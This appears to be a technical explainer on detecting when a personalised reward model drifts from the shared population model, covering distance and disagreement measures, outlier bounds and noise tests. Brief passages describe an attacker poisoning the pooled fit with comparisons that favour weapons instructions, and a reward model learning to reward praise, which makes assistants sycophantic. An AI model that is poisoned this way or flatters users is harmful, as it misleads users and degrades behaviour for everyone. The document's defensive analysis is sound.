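# Detecting when a personalised reward model has diverged from the shared population model

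## Personalised reward models and what it means for one to diverge

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and the score should predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of AI assistants collect people's choices between answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then use the model in place of the people. They train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it usually uses one reward model for everybody.

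A personalised reward model scores answers by one user's preferences. Most designs start with a population model, fitted on all users together, and add a small personal component for each user. Divergence is any measured difference between a user's personalised model and the population model. It is not in itself a fault, since a personalised model that never diverged would be the same as the population model. The concern is harmful drift, a narrower case in which the personalised model comes to reward answers that violate shared safety rules or go against the user's own considered interests.

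### Fitting scores to choices

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that nearly all of this work uses, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,A) − r(x,B))))

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. The loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, if the person picks A and −ln(0.27), about 1.31, if they pick B. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters to minimise the total loss over all recorded choices.

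The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the scale of the fitted scores can also vary widely between users. This is a good reason to compare how two reward models rank pairs of answers rather than their raw scores.

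The population model pools many people's choices. If 100 users compare the same two answers and 70 pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), about 0.85, at which the formula returns exactly 70%. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* and describe the result as majority voting. The population model describes an average user, who may not exist. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that when 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always choosing the popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy.

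Suppose 90% of users pick A with probability 0.8 and the other 10% pick it with probability 0.2. The population model gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 0.06 away from the majority and 0.54 away from the minority. Li and colleagues show that the smaller group is always further from the population model, and that its distance increases as the majority grows. A drift detector that uses distance alone is therefore biased against minorities even when no one's personalised model has gone wrong.

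### Ways to make the model personal

The most direct option is to fit a separate reward model for each user on that user's comparisons only, but hardly any user supplies enough of them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) states that this usually requires thousands of data points per user, which it calls often infeasible.

A second design keeps one shared network and feeds it a user embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the user. Li and colleagues build each user's embedding by adding a user-specific offset to a common embedding, and give new users the common part alone. They attach the embedding to the language model itself and skip the separate reward model, but the split is the same. They suggest interpreting the common part as the preferences users share on topics like factuality and safety, but the definition allows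 a user's offset to cancel part of it.

Poddar and colleagues treat the user's preferences as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. An encoder network infers a probability distribution over that variable from a few of the user's labelled pairs, and the reward model scores answers conditional on it. Their example is a population in which some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a known failure of this design, in which the scoring network can come to ignore the latent variable, so that training produces the same reward model for every user. Two users could then have different latent codes but identical rewards, so a distance between codes need not indicate a difference in rewards.

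Adapters change the model's weights instead of its input. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen model, often as the product of two thin matrices (LoRA). For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for retraining the whole matrix. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each user an adapter on the reward model but shares one of the two thin matrices across all users. The shared matrix fixes the directions in which any user's weights can change, and the user's own matrix sets how far they change in each direction.

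The fifth design, a shared basis with user weights, is the easiest to reason about. Barreto and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed versions of it at about the same time. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, e(x,y). A matrix V, the same for all users, reduces that list to a few partial scores, and the reward is their sum, weighted by the user's weights. For a new user, V stays frozen and only the weights are fitted, by ordinary logistic regression.

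Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split those weights in two, and their form makes divergence explicit:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)·V(w + d_u)

The whole population shares the weights w, and d_u is user u's deviation from them. Setting every d_u to zero leaves the population model. For example, answer A might beat answer B by 0.6 on the first of two partial scores and lose by 0.7 on the second. With w = (1.0, 0.5), the population gap is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, which gives a 56% chance of choosing A. A user with d_u = (−0.4, 0.6) has total weights w + d_u = (0.6, 1.1), so the gap is 0.36 − 0.77 = −0.41 and the chance of choosing A is 40%. The deviation changes the gap by −0.66, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

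d_u can be interpreted only together with V. Doubling every entry of V and halving all the weights leaves every reward unchanged but makes every d_u half as long. Eldagla and colleagues therefore work with products such as V(w + d_u), which stay the same under any such change of basis. The choices alone also do not determine how the weights are split between w and d_u, because adding a constant vector to w and subtracting it from every user's deviation changes no predictions. Penalties on the size of each part determine the split during fitting, so the "shared" part depends partly on how the developer set those penalties.

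The design can also limit how far a user's reward model diverges. Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which caps the distance between any two users' weights. Eldagla and colleagues drop that constraint so that one user can penalise what another rewards.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) puts shared-basis models in the same family as latent-variable models and ideal-point models, which represent a user as a point in space and rank answers by their closeness to it. In another variant from this family, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, use several scoring heads and a router that weights them according to the prompt, and personalise by adjusting the router.

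### The reference has to have a name

A personalised reward model's distance can be measured from the pretrained reward model or from the fitted population model, e(x,y)·Vw, and the two are easy to confuse. The pretrained model was trained before the developer had seen any of these users, possibly on quite different people. If a provider's users are mostly lawyers, for example, their reward models may all be far from the pretrained model but close to one another. The size of a user's adapter measures distance from the weights where its training started, so it measures distance from the population only if the provider first fits a population model and starts each user's adapter from it.

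The confusion has already occurred in published code. The released implementation of Bose and colleagues' method can penalise departures from the pretrained reward model's scoring direction. Eldagla and colleagues found that it discarded the scoring head when loading the model and used a column from an unrelated internal layer as the reference instead. Distances from that column would still have looked plausible.

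Both reference models can also change, since a provider may replace the pretrained model or refit the population model on new users and newer choices. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which training updates the shared starting weights and the base reward functions together. Preferences shift too, and *Controllable AI* (2026) lists becoming outdated as one of two ways a learned reward fails, along with exploitation. For the earlier user with total weights (0.6, 1.1), if a refit moves w from (1.0, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.3) while V and the user's total stay fixed, d_u changes from (−0.4, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8) and its length grows from 0.72 to 1.00, even though the user has made no new choices. A distance is therefore interpretable only alongside the version of the model it refers to. The population model, rather than the pretrained model, is the natural reference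 for measuring how one user differs from the rest.

### Four users at the same distance

A blind user who listens to answers through a screen reader may consistently prefer plain sentences, even though most people on the service like tables and bullet points. This is a legitimate minority preference because it is stable, uncommon, and breaks no shared rule. Barreto and colleagues count the inclusion of such "outlier" preferences among the main benefits of personalisation.

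A newcomer who has compared six pairs of answers may end up just as far from the population model by chance. With eight free weights and only six comparisons, some setting of the weights will nearly always reproduce all six choices, even if the newcomer chose by tossing a coin. Without a penalty or constraint, the fit then makes the weights ever larger, because widening the reward gaps between answers keeps lowering the loss. Cai and colleagues give this overfitting as the reason not to train a separate model for each user. Whether fitted personal components predict anything about real users is an open empirical question. Minority preferences can also be hard to tell from noise. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for fairer personalised reward models, notes that users with such preferences supply few training signals, which makes their rewards hard to learn. The screen-reader user may look like noise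 simply because few others resemble them.

The third user is drafting a business plan and, over several hundred comparisons, picks whichever answer praises it more. The reward model accurately fits plentiful, sincere data, but it has learned to reward praise. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models optimised for well-being, explains that when preference labels reward affirmation, models come to confuse emotional support with endorsement of the user's beliefs. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test set for over-personalised assistants, defines the resulting sycophancy as deference that puts agreement with the user ahead of objectivity or accuracy. The same process has worse results if the user's choices favour, for example, answers that encourage self-harm.

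Finally, someone opens an account to corrupt the model and submits comparisons that consistently favour instructions for making weapons. This is poisoning, and it can affect more than the attacker's own component. In the pooled fit that Eldagla and colleagues use, users influence the shared part, w, in proportion to the data they supply. An attacker who submits many comparisons can therefore pull w towards the poisoned preferences, which harms everyone and shortens the attacker's measured distance.

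All four can have a deviation of length 0.72, because length doesn't capture the direction of the deviation or the reason for the choices. Direction helps somewhat, since a taste for plain sentences points in a different direction from a taste for weapons instructions. But a crime novelist who wants graphic scenes and an attacker probing for violent content may deviate in the same direction. A small deviation can also be unsafe, because it can leave almost every ranking intact and reverse the few that concern self-harm.

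Barreto and colleagues recommend rules for data collection that separate genuine disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts or departures from prevailing ethical norms. The distinction is sensible, but somebody has to draw it, because these cases can't be told apart by the distance between the personalised and population models alone. The "prevailing" norms used to draw it are again the majority's.

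Four kinds of signal are available for detecting divergence. Nobody appears to have tested a detector built from them end to end on per-user reward models, and much of the evidence comes from related problems such as federated learning and fraud detection. The disagreement rate is the share of answer pairs held out of training that the personalised model and the population model rank in opposite order. Adapter distance measures how far a user's trained weights are from the shared weights or from other users' weights. An out-of-distribution score measures how much an input differs from the training data, which indicates where a reward model's scores are less reliable. Tests on policy-relevant categories use probe pairs whose correct order people have agreed in advance. These categories are the kinds of content for which a provider or a law sets rules that apply to all users.

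## Measuring how far two reward models disagree on held-out prompts

A user's reward model and the population model can agree on every pair of answers and still give different scores, because their scores can differ by a constant for each prompt. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's would count these constants as disagreement. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so a model can add 5 points to every answer about cooking and take 3 off every answer about tax without changing any predicted choice.

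Reward models can score on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten leading open reward models score every token (word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as the answer. One model's scores averaged 16.6 and another's −30.4. A different version of the latter model, from the same developer, averaged −9.3. The variance of the scores ranged from about 12 down to less than 0.001, so a one-point difference is minor for one model and more than 30 standard deviations for another.

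Subtracting one model's scores from the other's can also hide a real difference. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which all of a reward function's scores are tiny, so flipping their signs reverses every preference but barely changes the scores.

### Counting reversed pairs

The disagreement rate avoids both problems, because per-prompt constants and scale don't affect which of two answers a model ranks higher. Measuring it takes only computing time, so the sample can be large. With 500 independent pairs and a true rate of 20%, the estimate will usually fall within 3.5 percentage points of the truth, compared with 11 points for 50 pairs. Ten pairs from one prompt give a less precise estimate than ten pairs from ten prompts, because a model that ranks one pair wrongly will often rank others from the same prompt wrongly too.

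Papers often report a rank correlation instead, usually Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the disagreement rate. Christian and colleagues had ten models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia, and the average tau between two models was 0.55. That corresponds to disagreeing on the order of about 22% of pairs, though all ten models scored well on the same public benchmark.

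A third measure is the gap in predicted probability. In the earlier example, the population model gave answer A a 56% chance on one pair, and the model for the user with deviation (−0.4, 0.6) gave it 40%. The disagreement rate counts this as a full reversal, although the predictions are only 16 percentage points apart. On another pair, the population model might have a score gap of 3.0 and the user's model a gap of 0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 62% for the same answer. The disagreement rate doesn't count this 33-point difference because both models still prefer that answer.

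The probability gap is more sensitive than the disagreement rate, but it also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all of a user's weights makes every prediction more confident without changing any ranking. Fitting to very few comparisons tends to inflate the weights, so a new user can show a large probability gap simply because the model is overconfident. It seems sensible to report both measures and to treat a high probability gap with a low disagreement rate as a sign that the weights may be inflated.

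The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) ranks reward models by comparing them where they differ most. It attributes the unstable results of random sampling to samples that miss the meaningful disagreements. Searching for cases where the two models disagree is a good way to find examples for a reviewer. But the models will disagree far more often on these examples than in ordinary use, so a provider needs a separate random sample to estimate the disagreement rate.

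### EPIC and STARC

When two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, the resulting loss of reward can range from almost nothing to a great deal. Some distances from reinforcement learning research account for this by bounding regret, which is the reward an agent loses under one reward function when it optimises another.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first of them, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Their setting is an agent that moves between states and receives a reward R(s,a,s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Some changes to R make no difference to the best behaviour. If Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward leaves the optimal policies as they were, because the additions cancel along the agent's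 path except at its start. EPIC removes such differences before it compares anything:

1. Canonicalise. Replace R(s,a,s′) with R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)], where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any Φ terms cancel.
2. Normalise. Centre the results and divide by their spread, so that scale disappears.
3. Compare. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, and take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

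The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and Φ terms, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The case of an assistant that answers a single prompt is much simpler, because the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode then ends. There are no future rewards to discount, so γ is zero and the canonical reward is the score minus the average score of answers to that prompt. This subtraction removes exactly the per-prompt constants that have no effect in the Bradley-Terry model. Skalse and colleagues discuss the same simplification for one-off choices, where two utility functions are equivalent if they differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier.

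Suppose the population model scores three answers 12, 11 and 7, and the user's model scores them 3, 5 and −2. Subtracting each model's average leaves (2, 1, −3) and (1, 3, −4). Their correlation is 17/√(14 × 26), about 0.89, which gives a distance of 0.23. One pair in three is reversed, so the disagreement rate is 33%. The reversed pair contains the two best answers, so even at this small distance, an assistant that follows the user's model picks the second answer instead of the first. The population model scores that choice 1 point below its best answer, where the largest possible loss is 5.

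With many prompts, the provider has to decide whether to divide the scores by one spread for the whole model or by a separate spread for each prompt. A single spread preserves how much more the model's scores vary on some prompts than on others. Separate spreads give every prompt equal weight, including those where the model scores all responses nearly the same and the differences are mostly noise.

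The regret bound in Gleave and colleagues' main theorem is

regret under R_A ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K measures coverage. K is the largest factor by which optimisation makes any transition more common than it was in the comparison sample. For language models this factor ruins the bound. A fully optimal policy always gives the top-scoring answer. If an ordinary assistant would write that exact 100-token answer with a probability of one half at each token, the chance of sampling it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and K is about 10³⁰.

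The coverage problem is clearly much smaller with gentler optimisation, although the theorem concerns optimal policies and doesn't cover this case directly. For example, keeping the best of 16 sampled answers can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before. A provider that personalises by choosing among a few samples can therefore rely on a held-out comparison much more than one that trains the assistant heavily against each user's reward model.

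Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC distances (Standardised Reward Comparison) to give a stronger guarantee. Their canonicalisation also removes differences in how a reward is spread over possible next states, provided the expected reward stays the same. They then divide by a norm, a measure of overall size, and take the distance between the results. For any such distance d, they prove that there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

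J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁,R₂),

where J₁ is the expected total reward under R₁. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss relative to everything there was to gain or lose. They also prove the converse, that a large distance guarantees the existence of some pair of policies with a large loss. EPIC lacks both properties, because ‖R_A‖₂ can be huge when the achievable range is tiny, and because two rewards that order all policies identically can still have a positive EPIC distance.

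Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated problems with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, and a comparable STARC distance reached 0.856. In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm, they estimated distances from samples. The estimate was 0.90 between a reward function and an equivalent one, where the true distance is zero, and 1.71 between the same function and its opposite. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly, but a threshold set near zero would have raised a false alarm for the equivalent pair.

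STARC has no factor K because it accounts for every possible transition, which for an assistant means every possible answer. Any estimate from sampled answers has the coverage problem again. More fundamentally, if R_A is the population model, regret measures what is lost by the population's standards when the assistant serves this user. For the screen-reader user who dislikes tables, personalisation is meant to produce that loss. A large distance therefore shows only that the user wants something different, though a small one is reassuring about average behaviour on the sampled prompts.

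### Comparing a reward model with people

The disagreement rate gives the same weight to a pair on which people split 51 to 49 as to one on which they split 99 to 1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a disagreement score that distinguishes the two. It is the probability that a reward model and a randomly drawn person rank a random answer pair differently. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that also prefers A disagrees with 30% of them, and a model that prefers B disagrees with 70%. The score is the average of these shares over all pairs.

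Even the best possible model has a positive score wherever people disagree. Suppose that 90% of people agree on half the pairs, and only 60% agree on the other half. A model that always sides with the majority scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, and no model can do better. One user's model sides with the majority on the first half and against it on the second, so it scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. Another user's model goes against the majority only on the first half and scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Both users' models disagree with the majority on 50% of pairs, so a detector that used only the disagreement rate could not distinguish them.

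Reversing a pair on which a share p of people agree adds 2p − 1 to that pair's contribution. In this example, a reversal adds 0.2 on a contested pair and 0.8 on a consensus pair. The disagreement score is the best possible score plus a weighted disagreement rate, in which reversing a near-tie adds almost nothing. This weighting is a clear improvement for people whose tastes are unusual only where tastes vary.

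The disagreement score doesn't measure harm. If 90% of people like tables, a reward model personalised to a screen-reader user who dislikes them will often reverse the consensus ranking and get a high score. A model that ranks the more dangerous of two answers about self-harm higher may barely raise its score by doing so, if such prompts are rare in the sample or the raters were split on them.

The score also needs several people's votes on each pair, which the simple rate doesn't need. A provider without them could use the population model's predicted probability as p, but this is only as good as the model's calibration. The probability is also ambiguous, since 60% can mean either that six people in ten firmly prefer A or that everybody is nearly indifferent.

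### The outlier theorem and its constants

Halpern and colleagues call a reward function a (β,γ)-outlier if its disagreement score exceeds β times the best achievable score, plus γ. Here γ is an allowance, unrelated to the discount in EPIC. The multiplier β adjusts the threshold for how divided the population is. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the threshold in the example is 0.5, so the user who reverses consensus is an outlier, but the user who reverses contested pairs is not.

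One study of pairwise calibration sought a small weighted ensemble of reward functions that reproduces the spread of human opinion, not a way to police individual users. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the reward functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. It is ε-calibrated if the average squared mismatch is at most ε, so ε = 0.01 means a typical mismatch of about 10 percentage points. Drawing 25 people at random and using their true reward functions would achieve that on average. Nobody can observe those functions in practice, so the researchers trained up to eight models per dataset, fitting each to the errors left by the previous ones. Ensembles of two to four models often matched the votes noticeably better than any single model that always picks one side could.

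An ensemble might achieve this with a few extreme members, but Theorem 3 limits their weight. If an ensemble is ε-calibrated, then for any β of at least 2, its (β, (β+1)√ε)-outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β−1). There is also an ensemble that excludes those outliers and has a squared error of at most (√ε + 1/(β−1))².

The proof uses the fact that the average distance from one reward function to the members of the ensemble equals its distance from the ensemble's combined vote. Markov's inequality, which limits how much of a group can lie far above its average, then bounds the total weight of members far from that function. The combined vote differs from real opinion by at most √ε on average, so the allowance γ must be large enough to cover that error.

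The theorem's bounds are too loose to be of much use in a practical detector. At β = 2, the outliers can have a total weight of up to 1, which is the weight of the whole ensemble, and the bound on the pruned ensemble's squared error is at least 1, which no ensemble can exceed anyway. At β = 3, the outliers can still make up half the ensemble, and the error bound is at least 0.25. An ensemble that combines one reward function with its exact opposite, and so splits its vote evenly on every pair, never has a squared error above 0.25.

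Raising β tightens these bounds but soon makes outliers impossible. If the best possible score is 0.25, the worst is 0.75, which a model gets by always siding with the minority. At β = 3 the threshold is at least 0.75, so no model can exceed it. At β = 2.5, the theorem would flag the user who reverses consensus only if the ensemble's typical mismatch were below about 0.7 percentage points. Even then, outliers could hold up to two thirds of the weight.

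Real datasets are no more favourable. Halpern and colleagues report the average size of the majority per pair in four of them, and the other columns are calculated from those averages.

| Dataset | Average majority | Best possible score | Worst possible score | β at which no outlier can exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
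| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 5.3 |

On MultiPref, a collection of human judgements of AI answers, the definition is empty at every β the theorem covers. The true limits are probably lower still for datasets with few votes per pair, because a majority among four people tends to be larger than the majority in the population. Reddit TL;DR, in which people compared summaries of posts, has the highest limit.

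The pruning procedure in the proof is also a poor way to handle users. It sorts the ensemble's members by distance from the combined vote and drops the most distant ones, up to a total weight of 1/(β−1), even if none of them meets the definition of an outlier. This is harmless for an ensemble, because the theorem shows that the remaining members can still represent opinion fairly well. Applied to users at β = 5, the same rule would remove up to a quarter of them for being the most unusual. The definition of the disagreement score is still worth borrowing without the theorem's cut-offs.

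### When the user's own choices are necessary

Two reward models can rank a million answer pairs without human labels, so their disagreement rate is easy to monitor after every update. Comparing their rankings shows which prompts they disagree on, but not whether the user agrees with the personalised model.

The user's own choices can help show whether the personal component reflects their preferences or is just noise. The most informative choices are on reversed pairs, which the two models rank in opposite orders, because when both models prefer A, a choice of A supports them equally. Suppose the models reverse 40 of 200 held-out pairs and the user judges 30 of those 40. If the personal component were noise, the user should agree with the personalised model about half the time. They would agree 21 or more times by chance only about 2% of the time, so that result would be fairly good evidence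 that the component reflects real preferences. The test takes 30 judgements, far fewer than labelling all 200 pairs.

An outside judge can't replace the user in evaluating a personalised reward model. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* reports that three language-model judges agreed with human judgements 92.5% to 94.5% of the time. Such judges are useful for deciding which of two general-purpose reward models is better, but a judge that follows mainstream preferences would mark the screen-reader user's preference as an error every time.

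A user's choices on held-out prompts can show that a divergence reflects what they sincerely prefer, but not that it serves their considered interests or stays within shared rules. For example, a user who rewards praise for a business plan will also confirm that the flattering answer is better.

### Disagreement that comes from training alone

Two reward models can also disagree when nobody's preferences differ. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. Two runs on the same data with different seeds give somewhat different models, so the provider can't tell much from a disagreement rate of 10% until it knows what rate different seeds alone produce.

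Recent evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to collect preference data efficiently, trained a reward model with five seeds and tested each version on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Overall scores varied by about 0.011, but scores in the Ties category, which includes questions with several equally good answers, varied by 0.072. The variation in Ties scores fell to 0.008 when every run used the same seed. Training noise therefore has the most effect when answers are close in quality.

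Benchmark scores can stay stable while rankings change. Two models that are each right on 80% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of pairs, if they make the same mistakes, to 40%, if none of their mistakes overlap.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much individual scores vary. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze its language model, and trained ten scoring heads on top, each a single list of 2,048 weights. The design resembles a shared-basis personalised model in which ten "users" supply identical data. The variance across heads in the score for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. The gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

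The paper reports variances but no reversal rate. To see how the two are related, suppose the gap on a pair is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of heads will then reverse the pair, and two random heads will disagree on it 43% of the time. If the mean gap is 6 points with the same standard deviation, almost no heads will reverse it.

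Their figures may overstate the noise in a well-fitted head. The ten heads trained for only half a pass through the data, at a learning rate so low that each weight could move by roughly 0.02 at most. Common starting values for a layer of that size are about as large, so some of the variance probably comes from the random starting weights. A shared-basis model of the kind proposed by Barreto and colleagues, among others, can avoid this problem. With the basis frozen and a standard penalty on the size of the user's weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, which every seed should reach if training runs to the end. Adapters change weights deeper in the network, and their training is not guaranteed to have a single best solution.

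Reward models disagree more on unfamiliar prompts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on data like their training data and found that they diverged on data unlike it. They diverged more when their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. A user's personalised model normally starts from the population model and shares its pretraining, so the disagreement rate between two unrelated reward models, such as the 22% from Christian and colleagues, is too high a baseline.

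None of these studies reports how often repeated fits of the same user's model disagree on held-out pairs, which is the most important figure for detecting divergence. A provider can measure this directly. For adapters, it can refit the model with new seeds. For shared-basis models, where the seed should hardly matter, it can refit the weights on random resamples of the user's own comparisons. The resulting models may differ greatly for a user with six comparisons but should be nearly the same for a user with several hundred.

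## Studies of whether a user's fitted component is preference or noise

Refitting a user's model shows whether the personal component is repeatable, but a repeatable component may still fail to predict what the user will choose next. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with their Reward Basis Decomposition, which splits each user's weights into a shared part, w, and a personal part, d_u. After fitting, they set every d_u to zero. Any resulting loss of accuracy measures what the personal components had contributed.

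The researchers used two public datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on conversations with 21 language models, and many of the conversations are about contested values. Community Alignment covers 15,000 participants in five countries. The researchers kept Community Alignment's English data and users with at least 50 usable pairs, then sampled 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs each. They kept 1,029 users from PRISM, who had a median of only 15 held-out pairs. A frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters turned each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers fitted only V, w and the deviations on top. They held out whole conversation turns, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test, so pairs from one turn never appeared in both training and test data.

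### Setting every deviation to zero

On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model ranked 64% of held-out pairs correctly and the fitted model 67%. Setting every user's deviation to zero lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, a net difference of about six of the 9,010 test pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across fits. The three-point gain therefore came from the population part of the model.

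A penalty keeps the deviations small during fitting, and it might have suppressed real preferences, so the researchers tried nine penalty strengths, including zero. They found no gain at any of them. They also found no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

They also simulated new users by fitting V and w on 140 people, freezing both, and learning only a deviation for each of the other 60. The population model alone was right on 66.6% of the newcomers' held-out pairs. Adapting to five pairs per newcomer lowered accuracy by 1.24 percentage points, and adapting to 50 lowered it by 0.53. The five-pair drop has a standard deviation of 1.29 points over three runs, so it isn't clearly different from zero, but adaptation didn't help at any of the four sample sizes tried. A newcomer's model can therefore diverge from the population model without predicting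 that person's preferences any better.

A few users may benefit even when the average gain is zero. If 2 of the 200 users each gained ten percentage points, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, well within the noise, and the screen-reader user could be one of those two. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalised assistants in longer conversations, gives some evidence that effects vary between users. Most of the assistants it tested did worse for several groups of users when given a user profile, and the effect differed by up to 37.8 points between users with different feedback habits.

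### Planted preferences

A null result means little unless the method would have detected a real preference. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by planting preferences and checking whether the method found them.

The first check used 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten features and disliked others. All 60 judged the same pool of 1,200 answers. If each user had judged answers tailored to them, a single global model could have succeeded just by recognising which answers were tailored. In 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different answers. One global direction predicted 52% of held-out choices correctly, and each user's own fitted direction predicted 91%.

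The second check used PRISM's real answers. The researchers chose one direction in the embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and planted an artificial one that one group of users favoured and another opposed. With 15 pairs per user, the personal components reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a single global direction. Without the planted preference, the personal components reached 54%.

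But these planted preferences were easy to find. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, and the researchers left out pairs between which a user would have been nearly indifferent. In the PRISM check, the weakest planted signal was half the length of a typical difference between two answers' embeddings. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, such a difference typically has only 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction. The weakest planted signal was therefore about 32 times the natural amount, so a method can pass this check and still miss a preference of ordinary strength, such as a taste for plain sentences.

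Eldagla and colleagues write that their null result concerns what the method can recover from this representation and this amount of data, and that it doesn't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences. They took embeddings from only one reward model, which its developers had trained to predict general preferences, so it may have discarded some of the features on which individuals differ.

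Matching a preference to the right user is also harder than recovering the preference. Even in simulations, the method matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction rather than to another user's. Reviewers should therefore hesitate to treat a user's fitted component as a description of that user's values.

### A user's own direction against a stranger's

The same study includes a test that any provider could run. It scores a user's held-out pairs with the direction fitted to that user, then with the direction fitted to another user chosen at random. The difference in accuracy shows how much it helps to use the user's own component. This difference averaged 0.40 for the simulated users over four runs, and about 0.00 on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

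Comparing the user's model only with the population model can mislead. The split between the shared component w and the users' deviations is partly arbitrary, so some preferences that everyone shares can end up in every user's deviation. The user's model would then outperform the population model on this user's data, but so would another user's model. There is evidence that the fitted component has captured something about this user only if the user's model also outperforms other users' models.

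Before raising any alarm, the provider should test whether a user's component predicts that user's choices better than a stranger's component does, because noise alone can produce a large disagreement rate or a large distance. If it doesn't, its divergence is not evidence about the user. The provider should then reset the component or shrink it towards the population model, and has no grounds for investigating the person. The safety tests still apply, because a noisy component can reverse the ranking of two answers about self-harm as easily as one that reflects a real preference.

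People with stable minority preferences should do well on this test. A stranger's component will usually predict the screen-reader user's preferences badly, so the user's own component will have a large advantage. Someone with ordinary tastes may show no advantage because almost anybody's component suits them. Passing the test doesn't show that a component is harmless, because the user who rewards praise and the attacker would both pass.

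The main difficulty is how little data there is for each user. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.13 for 15 pairs and an accuracy near one half. If a user's model gets 10 of 15 pairs right, its measured accuracy is 67%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 85%. If all 1,029 PRISM users had a true accuracy of 63% and 15 held-out pairs each, about 60 of them would score 40% or lower by chance.

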